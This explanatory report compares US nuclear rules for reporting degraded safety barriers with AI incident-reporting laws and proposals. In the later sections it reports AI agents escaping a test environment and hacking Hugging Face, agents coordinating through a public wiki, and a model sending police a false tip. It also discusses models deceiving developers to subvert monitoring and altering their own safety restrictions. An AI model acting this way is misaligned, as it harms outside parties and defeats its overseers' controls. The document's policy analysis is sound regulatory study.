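# Reporting Degraded AI Safeguards: What Nuclear Barrier Rules Can and Cannot Supply

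## What must a nuclear plant report when nothing has gone wrong?

Nuclear power plants in the United States must tell the federal government when they find certain safety protections in poor condition, even if no radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires this in two regulations. 10 CFR 50.72 requires a prompt telephone notification, and 10 CFR 50.73 requires a written licensee event report. ("10 CFR" is Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the licensee is the company that holds the plant's operating licence.) The modern versions of both rules date from 1983, when the NRC was drawing lessons from the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, according to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013). They took effect on 1 January 1984, and the NRC amended them substantially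 in 2000.

Companies that build advanced AI systems depend on protections too. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers that screen for dangerous content, restrict who may use certain capabilities, guard the model's parameters (its "weights") against theft, and confine AI agents to isolated environments during tests. Any of these AI safeguards can stop working without anyone knowing until somebody checks. Should a developer have to report such a failure when no harm followed? Nuclear regulation is a useful place to start, because the NRC and plant operators have spent four decades arguing over what counts as a degraded protection, when the reporting deadline starts to run, and which faults are too minor to report.

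The terms hazard, degraded condition, near miss and incident are often confused. Suppose a plant's emergency diesel generator, which powers the cooling pumps when the grid fails, has a fault and won't start. The hazard is the source of possible harm, in this case radioactive fuel that keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. It is present even when everything in the plant works. The faulty generator is a degraded condition, meaning a protection that performs worse than the plant's safety analysis assumes, and it can last for months without anything happening. If the grid fails for ten minutes and comes back before the fuel overheats, the plant has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the power stays off and the fuel melts, that is an incident. Many people also count near misses as incidents, but limiting the term to events that cause harm keeps the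 two distinct. Because a degraded condition is a state rather than an event, a reporting scheme that waits for events can easily miss it.

The word "safeguards" can also mislead. In nuclear work it usually refers to the accounting and inspections that governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency use to check that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons. US law protects a class of security information, called "Safeguards Information", about how plants defend against attack. But some plants call their emergency systems "engineered safeguards", which is closer to the AI sense of a measure meant to stop a system from causing or enabling serious harm.

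### Three barriers between the fuel and the public

Reactor fuel is made of uranium oxide pellets. When the uranium splits, it produces fission products, including iodine, caesium and the gases xenon and krypton. These products account for most of the danger to people outside the plant, and three physical layers contain them.

The innermost barrier is the fuel cladding, a thin sealed metal tube around each stack of fuel pellets. The tube and pellets together make a fuel rod, and the tube keeps fission products out of the cooling water. The second barrier is the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which consists of the steel vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that hold the hot, pressurised water. It keeps the water around the fuel and holds in any fission products that leak through the cladding. The third barrier is the containment, usually a heavy structure of steel and reinforced concrete that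 surrounds the other two. It has to trap steam and radioactive material if the pressure boundary breaks.

The layers are nested, so a plant can lose most of one without any measurable effect outside the site. The plant then has less protection than its safety analysis assumed, even though nothing has gone wrong in the ordinary sense.

### Grounds for a report that need no harm

10 CFR 50.73 requires nuclear plants to report events an outsider would expect, such as radioactive releases above a set concentration or fires that threatened the plant. The current text, in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, also has five grounds for reporting that concern only the plant's protections.

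A licensee must report any event or condition that resulted in the plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". NRC staff interpret this phrase in Supplement 2 to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (September 2024), with examples for all three barriers: cladding failures beyond the expected number, flaws in the coolant system that fail an engineering code's acceptance standards, and a containment that leaks more than the plant's licence allows. In one case involving the pressure boundary, a licensee whose reactor was shut down but still hot found six leaking flanges where the control rod drives enter the vessel. Gaskets had deteriorated with age. Under one flange, corrosion had eaten away about half of one of the nut ring's two halves, and two of the four bolt holes in that piece no longer gripped their bolts. The flange had not come off, but the NRC still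 treats the case as reportable because the defect did not meet the code's standards.

The same paragraph of the rule covers an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded plant safety. A plant's licence rests on an analysis of what could happen and how the equipment would cope, and an unanalysed condition is one that analysis does not cover. Read literally, this would include almost everything, because some component is always out for testing or repair, and two unrelated components out at once make a combination that nobody studied. The Commission addressed this problem in 1983, writing that licensees should use engineering judgment and report such combinations only if the components are functionally related or the plant's safety is significantly compromised. Fire protection is one example. Plants keep duplicate sets of shutdown equipment, called trains, and separate them so that one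 fire cannot destroy both. If missing fire barriers leave the trains without enough separation, the licensee must report it. The licensee does not have to report a train that lacks its fire wrap if another train is in a different fire area, with the separation the plant needs.

A plant must also report any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of equipment needed to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, remove residual heat, control the release of radioactive material, or limit the consequences of an accident. Because the rule says "could have", the condition is reportable even if the equipment was never called on. The rule covers errors in procedure, design and analysis as well as physical defects. Such an error is reportable even if an engineer finds it while reviewing old documents, and the NRC sees "no basis" for treating discoveries of that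 kind differently from any others.

The licensee must also report failures with a common cause, because duplicate trains protect a plant only as long as they do not fail together. This requirement covers a single cause that made two independent trains inoperable in one safety system, or at least one train in each of several systems. (The NRC calls equipment "operable" if it can perform its specified safety function.) A separate clause covers a single cause that could have prevented trains in different systems from doing their job. The shared cause is itself a finding because it shows that seemingly independent protections can fail together.

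The last ground for reporting is operation that the plant's technical specifications prohibited. These are binding limits and test schedules in the licence, including limits on how long a plant may run with a given piece of equipment out of service. The plant must report a breach even if nothing came of it. The exceptions are breaches of purely administrative provisions, late tests that the equipment then passed, and cases where the plant had revised the specification before anyone discovered the event, so that it no longer prohibited the operation.

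To limit the number of reports, the "could have prevented" ground excludes the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available. This exclusion would normally cover a plant with one failed diesel generator and one working one. But the plant may still have to report the failure on another ground. Technical specifications typically let a generator stay out of service for only days, so a plant that finds its generator has been inoperable for months has probably exceeded that limit and must report on that ground.

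The other exclusion is for normal and expected wear. The regulation applies it only to the clause about one cause that could have stopped trains in different systems, alongside an exception for shared dependencies that follow naturally from the approved design. In Supplement 2, the NRC staff extended both exceptions to degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions. A part that wears out as expected in the plant's maintenance programme is therefore not reportable as a seriously degraded barrier. But this guidance is not binding, so a licensee who applies the exclusion to a worn barrier is relying on the staff's interpretation rather than an exception in the regulation.

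### When the clock starts

The telephone rule has three deadlines. A plant must report emergencies within one hour, along with any deliberate departure from the technical specifications that the rules allow in an emergency. It has four hours to report events such as the start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require. It has eight hours to report degraded barriers, unanalysed conditions, and conditions that could have prevented a safety function and still could when discovered. If the plant fixed a problem of that last kind before anyone noticed it, it needs to file only the written report. Common-cause failures and breaches of the technical specifications do not by themselves require a telephone call.

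All five grounds require the written report within 60 days after discovery. Unless the rule specifies otherwise, the licensee must report any such event or condition that occurred within three years before discovery, regardless of the reactor's power level at the time. The same three-year period applies to the telephone call for degraded and unanalysed conditions, and Supplement 2 explicitly states that the condition need not still exist when discovered. A plant that discovers in 2026 that its containment leaked too much for a month in 2024 must report it, even if a routine repair has since fixed the leak.

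The licensee's report must describe what happened clearly enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants but not this one. It gives dates, the cause and mechanism of each failure if known, how people discovered it, planned corrective actions, and earlier similar events at the same plant. It must also assess the safety consequences, including what other equipment was available to do the failed equipment's job. For a condition that hurt nobody, this assessment is probably the most informative part, because it shows the NRC how much protection was left. An informal conversation doesn't count as a report. Some plant staff had believed that telling the NRC's resident inspector was enough, and the NRC corrected them in its guidelines.

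The reporting deadlines run from "discovery". Under the general rule in the 2013 guidelines, if a technician sees a problem on Monday and an engineer reviews it on Friday, the 60 days run from Monday. This works badly when nobody can judge how serious a condition is by looking at it. Plants that telephone within eight hours of a suspicious reading will often have to withdraw the notification once the analysis is finished, and the NRC came to regard these retractions as a burden on both itself and the plants.

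Supplement 2 therefore defines discovery of a degraded or unanalysed condition as the moment when the condition occurs or when someone finds that it has occurred. But if deciding whether the condition is serious enough requires further evaluation, discovery is the moment when the evaluation that supports the condition's existence is complete. If a revised analysis reverses an earlier one that cleared the equipment, the reporting clock starts with the revised conclusion.

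This makes sense as engineering, but it is slightly worrying as regulation because Supplement 2 sets no number of days for the evaluation. The NRC asks only that the time be "commensurate with the potential safety significance of the underlying issue", and a company in no hurry could use that phrase to justify a long delay. The 2013 guidelines partly offset this. Under their general section on time limits, which remains in place, licensees should act, and if appropriate report, once significant doubts arise about whether equipment is operable. It isn't obvious how that fits with a definition under which discovery waits for the finished evaluation.

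### Two cases of leaking fuel

Two of the examples in Supplement 2 show the definition at work, and in both of them the early evidence was misleading.

In the more serious case, radioactivity at a pressurised water reactor showed that fuel rods had failed in the first months of operation. The projected number was 6 to 12. Towards the end of the operating cycle, the coolant averaged 0.025 microcuries per millilitre of iodine-131, a fission product that should stay inside the rods. After the shutdown the figure rose to 11.45, about 460 times as much. Shutting down a reactor with leaky fuel tends to flush iodine out through existing holes, so this ratio does not measure new damage. Inspections then found failed fuel in 136 of the core's 157 assemblies, the bundles that hold the rods. About 300 rods had holes through the cladding, 25 to 50 times the projected number.

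The holes were mostly the size of a pinhole. They came from machining debris that workers had left behind during the previous refuelling outage, when they repaired the supports of the thermal shield, a steel structure inside the vessel. The debris lodged between the bottom of the assemblies and the first of the grids that hold the rods apart, and over a long period it rubbed through the stainless-steel tubes. This one repair had damaged the innermost barrier in 87 per cent of the core's assemblies. The NRC calls the event reportable because the failures exceeded anticipated values and were unique or widespread. Its reasoning doesn't depend on a release, an injury, or damage to the other two barriers.

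Cladding damage is judged against anticipated values, not against zero. Plants expect a few leaking rods, and these do not amount to a seriously degraded barrier. This case was serious because the cladding was in much worse condition than the plant had reason to expect.

The other case began with a fuel test at a plant in cold shutdown. In "sipping", technicians sample the water or gas around a fuel assembly for fission products that have leaked out. The results seemed to show that a significant portion of one type of fuel had failed, with four leaking assemblies confirmed and 12 more suspected. The licensee notified the NRC after sipping the suspected assemblies only once, and it asked the fuel vendor for help. Further sipping and a review by the plant's reactor engineers found no failures beyond the four already confirmed. The abnormal readings came from fission products stuck in the crud,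 a layer of deposits on the outside of the rods. The event was not reportable because the cladding was not severely degraded. Under the 2024 definition, the licensee would not have had to telephone the NRC while that was still uncertain.

This example supports the NRC's case for waiting for an evaluation before reporting. A single round of testing suggested a problem up to four times as large as the real one, and an immediate report would have spread the error. In the debris case, the early estimate of 6 to 12 rods was far too low, and anyone who stopped there would have thought the barrier was in much better condition than it was. Waiting for the evaluation makes sense only if somebody carries it out, and the quality of the report depends on how thoroughly they investigate.

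### Are the rules about to change?

These reporting rules will probably change, though as of early October 2026 neither appears to have changed since July. The version of 10 CFR 50.73 in force on 16 July 2026 shows no amendment later than 2007. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, a presidential order to modernise them. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the proposed changes include an update to the "requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear power plants" and a reduction in routine reporting. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's own schedule, lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version. In October the NRC finalised a different rule, about reusing test data from military and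 Energy Department reactors, and called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Pressure to change the rules predates the executive order and has mostly concerned telephone notifications. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish every nonemergency notification under 10 CFR 50.72. The NRC's staff instead recommended removing six of the notifications, clarifying the guidance for two and leaving the rest alone. Supplement 2 came out of the same effort, as a quicker way to address some of the complaints. A later NRC draft would have dropped certain notifications and allowed other ways of making some of the rest. The NRC argued, in part, that some of these events need no prompt action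 from the agency, or that it can track them through existing processes. If the 2026 overhaul follows that draft, plants will make fewer urgent calls about conditions that hurt nobody, but they may well still have to explain those conditions in writing within 60 days.

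## What do AI laws require when a safeguard fails and nobody is hurt?

As of late November 2026, a developer whose safeguard silently fails usually has no legal duty to report it unless serious harm follows. California's law makes an exception for models that deceive their developer, and a voluntary European code appears to make a broader one. The US government has begun asking for reports of harmless failures but does not require them. The deadlines in these laws range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they apply only to events that the laws define as incidents, so the definitions matter more for a harmless failure.

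### California's four kinds of incident

California's main AI safety law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four types of critical safety incident, three of which require harm.

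Three of the meanings depend on harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. To pose such a risk, a model must threaten to contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

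Under the weights clause, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone gets hurt. The theft does lasting damage to the developer's protections, because nobody can reliably recall a copy. If the NRC applied the same rule to nuclear plants, a licensee could leave a leaking containment unreported until somebody downwind fell ill.

The one meaning that requires no injury covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the closest the definition comes to the nuclear requirement to report conditions that could have prevented a safety function. But it covers only safeguards that fail because the model deceives the developer.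 It does not cover a monitoring system that crashes, or a misuse classifier that an engineer disconnects by mistake during an update, though either failure leaves the developer just as exposed.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't make any other events reportable.

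SB 53 also doesn't define "discovering". NRC staff eventually had to fill the same gap for degraded barriers. A Californian developer that suspects its model of deception, but can't yet tell whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, has to decide for itself when the 15-day reporting period begins.

California's incident report can be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A nuclear licensee must also explain the cause and assess how much protection remained. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must also report.

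Other parts of SB 53 could reveal a harmless failure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Their commitments therefore have some of the force of a nuclear plant's technical specifications, although developers write the commitments themselves and don't have to report breaking them. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they are implementing the framework, so a company that knows a safeguard no longer works can't keep claiming that it does. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

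Those summaries are probably the closest thing in SB 53 to a degraded-condition report. If the containment around an internal agent failed and the company revised its risk assessment as a result, the state should hear about it. But the company has to do the assessment first, and a summary may leave out how long the safeguard was down.

A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for telling the state Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer could therefore have legal protection for disclosing a broken safeguard that the company had no duty to report.

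### New York's missing ground

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), both set a shorter reporting window, 72 hours, but use "essentially the same definition" of an incident as California. A harmless classifier failure would still not be an incident, so neither California's 15-day deadline nor the 72-hour one would apply to it.

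New York seems to have started with a rule closer to the nuclear one. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act appears to have listed a critical failure of technical or administrative controls among reportable safety incidents. A misuse classifier is a technical control, and a procedure for approving who may use a dangerous capability is an administrative one. Under that wording, a sufficiently serious failure of either could be reportable before anyone exploited it. Developers could still argue over what counts as "critical", much as nuclear licensees argue over "seriously degraded", but they would at least be arguing about the condition of the safeguard.

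If Fischer and Presta are right about the amended law, New York dropped this ground before it bound anyone. But "essentially" allows for differences in wording, so a developer with a broken control in January 2027 should check the enacted text before assuming that California's definition applies.

### The EU's incidents and model reports

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest model-level duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Fischer and Presta summarize these as incidents that lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The list is broader than California's, since an infringement of rights need not injure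 anyone physically. But it includes only outcomes, so it doesn't cover a safeguard that was out of action for a month without leading to one of them.

The Commission's guidelines go beyond the bare definition by including cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives more detail. Companies can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

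Signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists these deadlines and the required contents: a timeline, the harm caused, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. A report with these contents is much closer to a licensee event report than California's short statement is. The law firm act legal adds in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the duties apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment.

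The Code also appears to require signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. If so, a signatory whose weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within days, but would not have to report the theft in California unless it led to an injury.

None of this applies to a safeguard that has merely stopped working. The more relevant part of the Code covers the model report, in which a provider explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The Code appears to require a signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Suppose a company's justification relies on a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons, and an engineer finds that the classifier has been letting most of them through. The justification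 no longer holds, even if nobody with bad intentions noticed the gap.

This is the closest match to the nuclear duty among the AI rules in this area. The duty to report arises when the actual state of the protection doesn't match the safety argument, as with an unanalysed condition at a nuclear plant. But an updated model report is weaker than a licensee event report. Its deadline appears to be a reasonable time rather than a set number of hours or days. It also describes the current model, so a company could replace a failing classifier, revise the report, and say little about how long the classifier had been failing or why nobody noticed. And a company that hasn't signed the Code can try to satisfy the Act another way.

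### What officials did about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The statute's text helps explain that conclusion. The breach caused no known death or injury and fell far short of a catastrophe. Only the deception clause might plausibly apply, and an agent that escapes through a software flaw hasn't obviously deceived its developer. Fischer and Presta go further and find that none of the agent breakouts up to late November had clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws.

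OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The proposal defines a potential serious incident as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential data.

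The word "could" brings the proposal closer to the nuclear rules, because a developer might have to act before the agent had taken anything. The proposal is still narrow because it concerns what a model does to outsiders' security. It would cover an agent probing another company's servers, but probably not a test environment that was open to the internet for weeks without any agent leaving. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models getting around internal controls, but a duty to maintain a control doesn't require a developer to report that it failed.

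The same breach led to an investigation in Brussels. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened the investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it covered both companies.

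So far the investigation consists of requests for information about security, external evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the companies' original disclosures as voluntary, and notes that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the information it gets is inadequate.

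It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The harm arguably didn't fit the definition of a serious incident, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, disagree and read the current rules as leaving out research, testing and development.

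On either reading, a containment failure that stays inside the company's own network is probably not reportable as an incident. The Commission's argument depends on an effect in the EU market, and a silent failure has no such effect until something gets out of the network. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many degraded conditions that they find while the reactor is shut down.

The incidents companies report are a poor guide to what the law requires. In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a different case, in which thousands of agents had used a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A company facing a regulator with new powers may well report events that a court would later place outside the definition, and it could also stop reporting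 them.

### Requests and proposals in Washington

No federal law is equivalent to SB 53. In a September 2026 explainer, CNA found no general duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply in particular cases. A company listed on a US stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. A misuse classifier failure that exposes no data and has no effect on investors may trigger none of these laws.

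Congress has two relevant bills. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Department would designate which models the law covers, and their developers would have seven days to report an incident after discovering it. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders.

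Several of the bill's reporting triggers don't require anyone to be harmed. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, unauthorised access to weights, and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities. For weight protections, at least, the requirement would be roughly like the nuclear rules on barriers, because the loss of the protection would be reportable by itself. The listed triggers don't include a safeguard that fails through a bug or neglect. A developer would have to report that its model can help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but apparently not that the filter meant to block such help had stopped working.

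Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the breach became public. Its main purpose is to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the events that could justify an order include a model altering its own safety restrictions or subverting a monitoring mechanism. Both involve degraded safeguards, but only ones the model itself degraded. The bill would also require companies to report "technological incidents or failures" to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). "Failures" could cover a broken classifier, depending on how the bill defines it.

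The executive branch has moved faster than Congress, but without binding rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the task force's interest as extending to jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. The disclosure demand doesn't yet come with a definition of an incident or a known penalty.

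On 16 October, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define a "control near miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask companies to share information about both.

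This definition goes further than the state laws because it requires neither injury nor deception, but it still leaves out important failures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies don't treat a hidden malicious instruction in a web page as the primary cause of a control incident. For the same reason, the definition excludes a weakness in safety training that lets users extract dangerous advice.

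The practices do treat degraded safeguards as a reason to stop work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should have shutdown policies for when controls fail or monitors go down or are tampered with. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. This resembles a nuclear plant's technical specifications. Unlike the nuclear rules, however, the practices do not make the outage itself reportable. An outage while agents were running might count as a near miss, but the company would have to judge whether an incident was reasonably foreseeable.

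Even a compulsory rule with a good definition would depend on someone looking for failures. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September and notified the police in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would have started about two months after the event. Discovery could take much longer if a safeguard failed and no message was sent to anyone.

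The table compares the main rules and proposals. The NRC's rules come first, as the standard of comparison.

| Law or guidance | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a harmless safeguard failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 | A seriously degraded barrier, or one of four other grounds concerning the plant's protections | 8 hours by telephone for some grounds; 60 days in writing for all five | Yes |
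| California SB 53 | Specified deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses imminent danger to life | Only if the model used deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition, according to Fischer and Presta | 72 hours | Probably only in the same case; the 2025 text appears to have gone further |
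| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition, according to Fischer and Presta | 72 hours | Probably only in the same case |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, which the Act defines by its outcome | Without undue delay | Generally no, though non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches |
| EU Code of Practice, incident reports (signatories only) | A serious incident, apparently including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Only if it leads to such a breach |
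| EU Code of Practice, model report updates (signatories only) | Reasonable grounds to think the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds | Apparently a reasonable time | Apparently yes, if the justification relied on the safeguard |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Evasion of oversight, unauthorised access to weights, or certain dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Yes for weight theft and evasion; apparently no for a safeguard that simply stops working |
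| White House task force demand | "Incidents" involving a developer's models | Immediately | Unclear until the reporting process exists |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | A control incident or near miss involving an agent's uninstructed actions | None fixed | Yes if an agent compromised a control or foreseeably might have; no for jailbreaks |

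## Why require a report of a failure that caused no harm?

Serious accidents are too rare for a regulator to learn much from them. The United States has had one large accident that damaged the core of a commercial power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, while plants find degraded equipment every year. Similarly, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A rule that requires reports only after harm leaves out most of the evidence about how protections fail.

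A defect at one plant may also exist at others, whose owners won't know to look for it unless someone reports it. The regulator also has time to act while at least one layer of protection still works. Both points mattered in 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

The steel vessel of a pressurised water reactor has a removable lid, called the head. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head and carry the control rod drives. In 2001, after several plants had found cracks in their nozzles, the NRC asked plants how they inspected them. The Davis-Besse plant shut down to refuel on 16 February 2002 and examined its nozzles from below, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008). Three had cracks all the way through the wall.

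Workers found the worse damage by accident. On 6 March they stopped repairing one nozzle because the repair machine was behaving oddly, and as they removed the machine, the nozzle tipped over against its neighbour. Sound steel would have held it in place. The next day, after clearing boric acid deposits off the top of the head, they found a large cavity. Reactor cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out through the cracks, and the acid had eaten away the steel.

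The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only the vessel's inner lining was left, about three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel. The lining resists corrosion, and it held the pressure even though the vessel's designers had not counted on it to do so. An NRC inspection team still called the damage an unacceptable reduction in the safety margin of one of the plant's three principal barriers. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* includes a September notice of a crack in the lining.

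Davis-Besse, often called a near miss, was strictly a degraded condition, and it had been worsening for several years before anyone saw it. The NRC and the industry had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected plant staff to notice a leaking nozzle before the boric acid did serious damage. At Davis-Besse, acid and corrosion particles clogged filters, deposits built up on the air coolers, and photographs from 2000 show large amounts of acid on the reactor head. Staff missed all these signs, and the plant had repeatedly deferred work that could have exposed the problem earlier.

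The NRC then ordered every plant susceptible to the same damage to inspect the surface of its reactor head for leaks and acid deposits, and to check its nozzles with methods that find cracks before they leak. Information about cracks at other plants had led to the inspection that exposed the Davis-Besse cavity, which in turn led to these inspections. Davis-Besse is weaker evidence for reporting rules themselves, because the modern rules had been in force for 18 years and could not prompt a report of corrosion that nobody had found.

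### From a corroded lid to a probability

The NRC uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to make its own estimate of how close a plant came to an accident. A review committee urged the agency in 1978 to analyse possible accident precursors, and the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

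The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. A contractor reviews licensee event reports, recently 100 to 200 a year in full, and screens out about 85 per cent of reports using mostly qualitative criteria, such as whether an important safety system lost its function. An analyst examines the rest. If a case still looks serious, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match the actual state of the equipment. The model contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core.

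The next step depends on whether the plant had an event, such as a loss of grid power. If it did, the analyst treats the event as given and calculates the conditional probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was degraded but no event required it to work, the analyst calculates the increase in the probability of core damage. This is the probability over the period when the equipment was degraded, minus the probability over the same period with the equipment in its normal state.

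Suppose a plant normally has a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year, and a failed pump makes that chance ten times higher. If nobody notices for three months, the failure adds about 45 in a million to the chance of core damage. The NRC calls a degraded condition a precursor if it adds at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it adds at least one in a thousand. The NRC includes significant precursors in reports to Congress.

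The length of the period matters a great deal for silent failures. A diesel generator that fails its monthly test may have been useless since the last test it passed. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the analyst has to consider that the plant may have had no working generator on those days.

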